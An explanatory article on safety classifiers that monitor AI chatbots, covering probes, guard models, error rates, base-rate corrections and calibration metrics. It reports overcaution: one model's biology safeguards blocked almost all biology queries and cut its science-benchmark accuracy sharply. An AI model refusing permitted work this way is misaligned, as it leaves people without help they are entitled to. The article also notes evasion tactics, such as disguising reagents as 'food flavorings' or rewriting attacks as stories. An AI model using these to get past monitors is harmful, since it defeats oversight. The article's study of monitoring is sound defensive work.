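# Calibration of safety classifier scores and the effect of score smoothing on error rates

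## Safety classifiers, their scores and the two kinds of error

Safety classifiers screen conversations between people and an AI language model for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer chatbots run them alongside the main model because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A safety classifier produces a numerical score, and the service acts when the score passes a fixed threshold. It may cut the answer off, or hand the conversation to a stronger classifier or a less capable model.

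Most safety classifiers are either probes or guard models. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it guards. A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) makes the same distinction between "native" guards, which use signals from the protected model, and "external" ones.

### What happens during a guarded conversation

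The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how a classifier can work while the chatbot is still writing. The chatbot and the classifier receive the user's prompt at the same time. The classifier scores the prompt, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt. If the conversation goes ahead, the classifier scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so a bad score can stop the response mid-sentence.

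Prompts and responses need separate scores because either can introduce harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that advises stealing one from a zoo, where only the response is harmful. A response can also look harmless until it is read with the prompt. For instance, attackers have told models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which leaves a classifier that reads only the output with little evidence of harm. For that reason, the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at Anthropic, scored the user's prompt and the model's response together.

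How often to score is also a choice. *SentGuard* (2026) treats scoring every token and scoring only the finished response as the two extremes. Scoring every token allows the fastest reaction, but it requires one classifier call per token and often evaluates incomplete thoughts. Scoring the finished response gives the classifier the full context, but it happens too late to stop anything the user has already read. *SentGuard* scores each sentence and shows it to the user only after it has passed.

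When the biology classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a flag from the first classifier, a probe, only triggers a second classifier, which uses more compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the two stages together flagged 0.05%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, those rates would mean about 55,000 checks by the second classifier and 500 refusals.

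### How a probe produces its score

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The result z is a logit, a score on an unbounded scale. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

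σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A toy probe takes three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −1. Its logit is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Because the sigmoid always rises as the logit rises, a threshold of 2 on the logit flags the same cases as the matching threshold of about 0.88 on the score.

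Real probes have many more inputs. Cunningham and colleagues fed theirs the activations of every layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a single layer from the middle of the model, and in some of their probes they replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. Both approaches are attractive because they add little computation. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put this at roughly 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

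### How a guard model produces its score

A guard model answers in words. Llama Guard, the system of Inan and colleagues, receives the conversation along with a list of forbidden categories, and the first token of its output is either "safe" or "unsafe". Behind that token lies a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the score comes from there. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual recipe, which is to keep only the logits of the two label tokens and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

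score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^z(unsafe) turns this into the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. A guard model's score and a probe's score therefore have the same mathematical form, though the logits come from very different amounts of computation.

The recipe has variants, and they do not always give the same number. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of different spellings of "Yes" and "No" among the likeliest first tokens. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also uses "Yes" and "No", with two adjustable constants that can soften the score. *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability of whichever label the model printed, and subtracts it from 1 if that label was "safe". Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, "safe" 0.50, and other words the remaining 0.20. Rescaling gives 0.30/0.80, or 0.375.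 The *TWGuard* rule gives 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. With a threshold at 0.4, one rule flags the case and the other lets it pass. (A guard model that has learned its output format should waste far less probability on other words, so the gap will usually be smaller.)

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the exchange is unsafe only if the score is calibrated, meaning that among cases scored p, a fraction p are unsafe. Neither formula guarantees calibration.

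When a classifier scores every token, its scores jump around from one token to the next. Many systems smooth the scores by averaging them across neighbouring tokens before comparing them with the threshold. "Smoothing" here refers to this averaging, not to label smoothing, a training technique that replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, or to adding random noise to a classifier's inputs.

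### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. It can flag something harmless, a false positive or false alarm, or it can let something harmful through, a false negative or miss. Take a service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. One day's traffic then looks like this, with the false alarms rounded from 999.9:

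| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios of cells in this table.

- The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the system flags: 90%.
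- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag, or 1 minus the detection rate: 10%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 0.1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, harmful or not: 1,090 in 1,000,000, or about 0.11%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 90 in 1,090, or about 8%.

Precision is the surprising one. A classifier that errs on one harmless exchange in a thousand sounds excellent, and yet eleven of every twelve flags land on somebody who did nothing wrong. The cause is the base rate. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny fraction of them swamps the 90 correct flags. In general:

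precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

This effect doesn't show up in test sets because their makers include many harmful examples. About two-fifths of the 4,500 examples in the *ShieldGemma* test data are harmful. At that base rate, a classifier with the same 90% true positive rate and 0.1% false positive rate would have 99.8% precision.

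People also confuse the flag rate with the FPR, which is easy to do because the two are close when harm is rare. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and define it as the proportion of all queries refused. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, correct flags would account for 0.009 percentage points of the 0.05, and the FPR would be about 0.04%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the share of harmful traffic. The flag rate is more practical to measure, because anyone can compute it from logs without knowing which exchanges were really harmful.

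A classifier's FPR and FNR also depend on the kind of traffic it receives. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts at a single threshold on several kinds of traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. At the rates for ordinary prompts and plain attacks, the service in the running example would get about 7,000 false alarms and 91 correct flags a day, a precision of 1.3%.

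All of these numbers also depend on what counts as harmful, and test sets define it differently. The Qwen Team gave its guard models a middle label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The model's judgements are the same in both modes, and only the counting of this label changes. The team scored the results by F1, which combines precision and detection rate. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest model scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored higher in loose mode, with 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

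### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. How steep the exchange is depends on how far apart the classifier places harmful and harmless cases. For an illustration, suppose that the logits of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with its centre at −3, those of harmful exchanges follow one with its centre at 1.37, and both have a standard deviation of 1. These values reproduce the running example when the threshold on the sigmoid score is 0.52. Other thresholds would give the following daily results:

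| Threshold | FPR | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1% | 98% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.52 | 0.1% | 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 0.01% | 74% | 74 | 100 | 43% |
| 0.78 | 0.001% | 54% | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Going from the second row to the first catches eight more harmful exchanges a day but adds about 9,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what harm a missed exchange can do and what happens to the people whose exchanges are wrongly flagged. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so readers shouldn't rely too much on the exact figures, but with any classifier, catching more harmful exchanges this way also produces more false alarms.

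To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the illustration, the AUROC is 0.999 for every row of the table, even the one where 99 flags in 100 are wrong, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It also averages over a wide range of operating conditions, and when harm is this rare a service operates at one extreme of that range. *TWGuard* and *ShieldGemma* instead report the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which depends on the base rate of the test set, not the service's.

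When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it openly accepted more wrongly blocked queries in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the safeguards were "tuned first for robustness", and they blocked almost all biology queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests the safeguards reduced the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

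In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. That figure covers all flags, including correct ones, so it does not measure the change in the false-positive rate alone. Anthropic achieved the reduction by rewriting the rules on which biology questions are off limits and retraining the classifier on new data, not by moving the existing classifier's threshold. These changes affected both what counts as an error and how well the scores separate prohibited questions from allowed ones. By September, Anthropic's help page listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

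## What it means for a safety score to be calibrated

A safety score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of unsafe exchanges:

P(unsafe | score = p) = p

A safety classifier is calibrated if, for every score p it produces, a fraction p of the exchanges given that score are unsafe. If it gives a score of 0.2 to 500 exchanges, for example, about 100 of them should be unsafe. Calibration depends on the population of exchanges as well as the classifier, so a score can be calibrated on a test set and badly miscalibrated on a service's own traffic.

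### Calibration and ranking

Ranking is the ability to give harmful exchanges higher scores than harmless ones. A calibrated classifier may be unable to rank, and even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee calibration.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of calibration without ranking, a forecast that assigns the same probability to every case. In the running example, a classifier could give every exchange a score of 0.0001, the base rate. Its calibration would be perfect, because exactly 1 in 10,000 of the exchanges with that score are harmful, but any threshold would flag either every exchange or none.

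Suppose a classifier gives 0.4 to every harmful exchange and 0.3 to every harmless one. A threshold of 0.35 separates the two groups without error. But as probabilities, the scores imply about 300,000 harmful exchanges a day, when there are only 100.

Most real forecasts fall in between. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave rain a probability below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasters could clearly tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

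Adjusting the scale of a classifier's scores doesn't change which combinations of errors it can achieve. Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then for any score s and threshold t:

s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t)

A threshold of g(t) on the new scores therefore flags the same exchanges as a threshold of t on the old ones, with the same FPR and FNR. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.67 produced 74 correct flags and 100 false ones a day. If an engineer squares every score, a threshold of 0.67², or about 0.45, produces the same 174 flags. Squaring changes the calibration, though, because an exchange that scored 0.9 now scores 0.81, and the two numbers can't both be the right probability.

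To keep the same error rates, the engineer has to move the threshold along with the scores. Leaving it at 0.67 after squaring the scores would have the same effect as raising the original threshold to 0.82. The function also has to be *strictly* increasing. If software rounds all very high scores to 1.0, no threshold can separate those exchanges, and some pairs of FPR and FNR are no longer achievable.

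AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect miscalibration. Flores and colleagues describe AUROC as measuring how an ideally calibrated version of the classifier would perform, rather than how its actual outputs perform.

### What calibrated scores are good for

A service that only wants to flag the highest-scoring 0.1% of its traffic doesn't need calibration, because it can pick the threshold from the scores themselves. Calibration matters when someone wants to use the scores as estimates of risk.

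The sum of calibrated scores is the expected number of unsafe exchanges. If the scores of 1,000 flagged exchanges add up to 80, human reviewers can expect to find about 80 unsafe ones. Calibrated scores also let a service set its flagging threshold by how bad each kind of error is. If missing an unsafe exchange is 99 times as bad as flagging a safe one, flagging is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%.

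A service with one fixed threshold doesn't need fully calibrated scores. Flores and colleagues point out that it needs only cases scored above the threshold to be unsafe more often than the threshold value, and cases below it less often. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat pieces of evidence as if they were independent, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore recommends finding the right threshold for them by experiment.

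Calibration also lets us compare and combine scores from different classifiers. A score of 0.7 from a biology classifier and 0.7 from a cybersecurity classifier mean the same probability of harm only if both are calibrated. Combining scores also requires an assumption about how the classifiers' evidence is related. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a calibrated score of 1% means that the evidence has multiplied the odds of harm by about 100. If two classifiers each give 1% to the same exchange, and their evidence is independent once we know whether the exchange is harmful, together they multiply the odds by about 10,000, which gives a probability of about 50%. Two classifiers trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, so the true probability would usually be lower.

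### Two definitions of calibration

Papers on guard models often use a different definition. Liu and colleagues look at the classifier's confidence in whichever label it predicted, "safe" or "unsafe", and call it calibrated if:

P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p

If calibration is defined by the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, a score of 0.1 for "unsafe" becomes a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". This definition therefore groups exchanges that scored 0.1 with those that scored 0.9. When harm is rare, the many easy "safe" cases can hide very poor scores on the "unsafe" ones.

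The classifier from the running example shows how bad this can get. Suppose that it gives 0.999 to every exchange it flags and 0.001 to every other exchange:

| Score for "unsafe" | Exchanges | Observed rate of harm | Confidence in the label | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,090 | 8% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 998,910 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

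The classifier is 99.9% confident in every label, and 99.9% of its labels are correct, so it is almost perfectly calibrated by Liu and colleagues' definition. But the service acts only on exchanges with a score of 0.999, and each of those has only an 8% chance of being harmful.

If the probability of "unsafe" is calibrated and the classifier always predicts the likelier label, its confidence is calibrated too. The definition at the start of this section is therefore the stricter one, and "calibrated" has that meaning here unless a measurement used the other definition.

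### Correcting for the base rate

Developers usually train safety classifiers on data with a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic contains. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) shows why this is reasonable, using records of pairs of countries in which only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were at war. Researchers could keep all the wars, discard almost all the peaceful observations and lose little information, as long as they corrected the probabilities afterwards.

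The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. Write π for the base rate. The odds that an exchange with features x is unsafe are:

P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket compares how common such exchanges are among unsafe cases with how common they are among safe ones. The second bracket holds the prior odds, the odds before anyone has looked at the exchange. If only the base rate changes between training and use, the first bracket stays the same. Taking logarithms and subtracting the training version from the deployment version gives:

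corrected logit = original logit + log[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − log[π_train / (1 − π_train)]

The correction adds the same constant to every logit. For example, a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might give an exchange a score of 0.99, which is a logit of about 4.6. The log prior odds were 0 in training and are −9.21 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the correction adds −9.21. The corrected logit is about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

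Other scores from the same probe shrink just as dramatically:

| Score on balanced data | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

The correction lets readers interpret the scores as risks. It doesn't change the trade-off between false alarms and misses, because adding a constant to every score keeps the scores in the same order.

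The formula needs the new base rate, which a service may not know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed estimating it from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts with the training base rate as its estimate, corrects all the scores, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on balanced classes. When 10% of the test cases were positive, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting them with the true base rate gave an accuracy of 94.0%.

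An error of 4.7 percentage points did little damage there, but it would make the results worthless for a service whose true base rate is 0.01%. Overestimating that rate by even 0.1 points would make the estimate eleven times the true value. Small corrected probabilities are roughly proportional to the estimated base rate, so they would also be about eleven times what they should be.

The correction also relies on harmful and harmless exchanges in training each resembling their counterparts in use. King and Zeng illustrate how this can fail with a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy people from the general population. The two groups differ in more than cancer, since the patients also sought medical care and got the right tests. A safety classifier could have the same problem if its harmful examples came from professional testers and its harmless ones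 from ordinary users, because it might partly learn to recognise testers. King and Zeng suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease. For a safety classifier, this would mean including harmless questions on the same sensitive topics from similar users.

New jailbreaks also violate the assumption because they change what harmful exchanges look like, as does rewriting the policy, because it changes the labels. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes both changes from "prior probability shift", the only kind this correction handles.

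Finally, the original score has to be calibrated on the training population. If exchanges with a score of 0.99 were unsafe only 95% of the time on balanced data, the corrected probability would be 0.2%, not 1%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports this problem in an image classifier whose probabilities were miscalibrated even when the class proportions hadn't changed. Shifting the log probabilities by a constant wasn't enough, so the paper also rescaled them.

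### Calibration within groups

A classifier can be calibrated over all traffic and miscalibrated for every group within it. Suppose that 1,000 exchanges receive a score of 0.3:

| Language | Exchanges | Unsafe | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Other languages | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score is exactly right overall because two errors cancel out. It is too high for English and far too low for the other languages. With a threshold of 0.5, the service would let through all 140 unsafe exchanges in the other languages, even though more than half of the exchanges in that group are unsafe.

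Differences in base rates alone can cause this. If the balanced probe gives 0.99 to an exchange on a topic where 1 in 100 exchanges is harmful, the corrected probability is 50%. On a topic where only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it's 0.1%. This assumes the probe's scores behave the same way on both topics, which they may not. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues tested wrongly flagged harmless cybersecurity questions at nearly ten times the rate of ordinary prompts. Length can have a similar effect if a classifier scores long exchanges higher whether or not they are harmful.

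Liu and colleagues measured guard models' expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, on responses from ten chatbots. For Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on responses by Llama 2 to 49.4% on those by Solar. These figures use the confidence definition and leave out the direction of each gap, so they show that calibration varied widely between chatbots but not whether the errors for different chatbots cancelled out.

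*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a stronger requirement that scores be calibrated on many overlapping subsets of the population at once. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue in *MCGrad* (2025) that companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration because existing methods require people to specify the groups by hand, don't scale well, and may worsen other measures of performance.

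An overall average can also hide errors in small groups. A group that makes up 0.1% of traffic can have scores that are wrong by 50 percentage points and still add only 0.05 points to the overall average error. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates each group's calibration error separately and reports the largest. When harm is rare, though, there may not be enough data to do this well. If the service in the running example divided its traffic by 20 languages and 10 topics, its 100 harmful exchanges a day would be spread across 200 groups.

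### The Brier score and its decomposition

It's often useful to have one number that rewards both calibration and the ability to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Brier proposed such a score for weather forecasts in 1950. In its modern form, it is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for an unsafe exchange and 0 for a safe one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

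A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

If the true probability of harm is q and the classifier reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. Since lower Brier scores are better, exaggerating the probability makes the expected score worse.

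Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose that n_k of the N exchanges receive the score p_k, that a fraction o_k of those are unsafe, and that the base rate is π. Then:

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − p_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − π)²
- uncertainty = π(1 − π)

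Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed rates at different scores differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no classifier can change it.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that one can get the same three terms by calculating the Brier score of three sets of forecasts: the original scores, recalibrated scores that replace each p_k with the observed rate o_k, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Here they are for the classifier that gives 0.999 to its flagged exchanges and 0.001 to the rest:

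| Forecast | Brier score × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Original scores (0.999 and 0.001) | 1,009 |
| Recalibrated scores (0.083 and 0.00001) | 93 |
| Base rate for every exchange (0.0001) | 100 |

Reliability is 916, the difference between the original and recalibrated scores. Resolution is 7, the difference between the constant forecast's score and the recalibrated score. Uncertainty is 100, the constant forecast's score.

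By Brier score, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful exchanges is ten times worse than one that catches nothing. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and this classifier's resolution is far smaller. This is entirely due to miscalibration. Recalibrating the classifier would cut its Brier score from 1,009 to 93 without changing its flags, provided the threshold moved too. Even then, it would beat the constant forecast by only 7%, so the Brier score is a poor guide to how well a classifier detects rare harm.

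The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution. This is true of corrections that use only the score, but information about groups can add resolution. In the language example, replacing the shared score of 0.3 with 0.2 for English and 0.7 for the other languages lowers the Brier score on those exchanges from 0.21 to 0.17. It also changes the order of the exchanges, which no strictly increasing transformation of the score could do.

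A classifier can have high resolution and still rank cases badly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a score of 0 to every positive case and 1 to every negative one. Its resolution is as high as possible because the scores separate the two classes completely, but its reliability term is 1, the worst possible value.

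## Checking calibration with reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate of unsafe exchanges against the predicted probability. To draw one, a service groups labelled exchanges by score and plots the share of each group that is unsafe against the group's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points fall close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

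### Drawing and reading the diagram

The labelled exchanges should be a random sample of the traffic of interest, because calibration depends on the population. Published test sets rarely meet this condition. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured the calibration of general-purpose models and guard models on seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items from each. This balance makes the models easy to compare, but the measurements don't apply to a service where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The sample should also exclude anything used to train the classifier, and the people who label it shouldn't see the scores, which might sway them.

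Suppose that a service labels 1,000 exchanges, chosen at random from those that users have reported. Harm is far more common there than in ordinary traffic. The service sorts the exchanges into five bins:

| Score | Exchanges | Mean score | Unsafe | Observed rate | 95% interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 24 | 4% | 3–6% | 0.01 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 30 | 20% | 14–27% | 0.10 |
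| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 30 | 30% | 22–40% | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% | 0.30 |
| 0.8–1 | 100 | 0.95 | 70 | 70% | 60–78% | 0.25 |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each observed rate. They come from Wilson's formula, where n is the number of exchanges in the bin, o is the observed rate and z is 1.96:

[o + z²/2n ± z√(o(1 − o)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Each row becomes one point on the diagram, with its interval as a vertical bar. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing the point at the bin's mean score rather than its midpoint. The top bin's midpoint is 0.9, and placing the point there would make the gap look five percentage points smaller than it is.

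The scores overstate the risk where a point falls below the diagonal and understate it where a point falls above. In the lowest bin, the interval includes the mean score of 0.05, so the labels are consistent with calibration. In the other four bins, the whole interval lies below the mean score. For example, only 70% of exchanges that score about 0.95 are unsafe.

An overconfident classifier gives scores too close to 0 and 1, so its points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident classifier shows the opposite pattern. A wrong base rate produces a different pattern because it shifts every logit by the same amount. The classifier in the table has logits about 0.2 too high in the bottom bin and 2.1 too high in the top one, so a wrong base rate doesn't explain its errors, and adding a constant to every logit wouldn't correct them.

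A single curve can still hide opposite errors for different groups, such as English and other languages in the earlier example. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that shows two points per bin, one for each of two groups. The groups are chosen to make the difference between them as large as possible. Drawing the diagram requires information about each exchange beyond its score.

### Expected calibration error and its faults

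The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k holds n_k of the N exchanges, with a mean score of p_k and an observed unsafe rate of o_k, then:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |o_k − p_k|

For the reported exchanges, this is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.081, so the bins are off by 8.1 percentage points on average. Values computed from the confidence in the predicted label, such as those of Liu and colleagues, aren't comparable with this one.

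ECE can miss errors that cancel out within a bin. For example, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might contain 100 exchanges that score 0.62, of which 50 are unsafe, and 100 that score 0.78, of which 90 are unsafe. The mean score and the observed rate are both 0.70, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 reveals a gap of 0.12 in each half.

The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram when there is no such cancellation. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, which they treat as an artefact of a bin with too few forecasts.

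Tiny changes to the scores can have the same effect. Suppose that half of the exchanges in a sample are unsafe, and that the classifier gives 0.501 to those and 0.499 to the rest. With a bin boundary at 0.5, the average score in each bin differs from the fraction of unsafe exchanges by 0.499, so the ECE is 0.499. If the classifier gave 0.5 to everything, the ECE would be 0, even though no score would have changed by more than 0.001. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses these jumps, or discontinuities.

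In small samples, ECE is usually too high. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show gaps by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. If the true rate in a bin is p and the bin has n labels, the average gap from chance alone is roughly:

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 labels spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.7 points would take 100 times as many labels. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the ECE was systematically too high. They also found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

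Using fewer bins reduces the noise but allows more cancellation. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size but also depends on the true calibration curve, which is unknown in advance. These errors can lead to a poor choice of recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, the researchers used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods, then chose again using their best estimate of the true error. The two choices matched for only three of the ten classifiers.

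Lane points out that with enough labeled examples, a statistical test will reject perfect calibration for any real classifier. The size of the gap between scores and observed frequencies, and the scores at which it occurs, matter more than whether the classifier passes the test.

### Alternatives to fixed bins

One simple change is to give every bin the same number of cases. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) recommends this because equal-width bins often leave most of the cases in one or two bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that it also reduces the bias. Their own method chooses the number of bins automatically, starting with two and adding more until the observed rate falls from one bin to the next. It then uses the last number before that happened. For seven of the ten image classifiers, this estimator led to the same choice of recalibration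 method as their best estimate of the true error.

The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins doesn't always matter. Hu got the same ordering of models with both, but the differences between those models were large. For a service where harm is rare, equal-count bins are a poor choice unless there are very many. With ten equal-count bins, the top bin would hold 100,000 of a million exchanges, and the 1,000 with the highest scores would make up only 1% of it.

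Another approach, proposed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), is to keep the bins and subtract an estimate of the bias caused by noise. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives a quick way to calculate this bias. It treats each bin's observed rate as the centre of a normal distribution with variance o_k(1 − o_k)/n_k, computes the average gap over that distribution, and subtracts the measured gap to get the estimated bias. For the 1,000 reported exchanges, the correction is only about 0.05 percentage points, because most of the gaps are several times larger than the noise. For the perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 labels, it would lower the average ECE from about 7 points to about 4, so a "debiased" ECE can still be well above the true value.

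Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the exchanges from lowest to highest score and starts with each one as its own group, with a rate of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Whenever a group's rate is higher than the next group's, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged group the average rate of its exchanges. It repeats this until no group has a higher rate than the next.

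For example, six exchanges might have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, where the second, fifth and sixth are unsafe. Their unsafe rates start as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second rate is higher than the third, so they merge at 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three merge at 1/3. The final rates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, and the flat stretches are the bins. In one of the rain examples, the method gave all forecasts between about 17% and 38% the same rate of rain, 12.5%.

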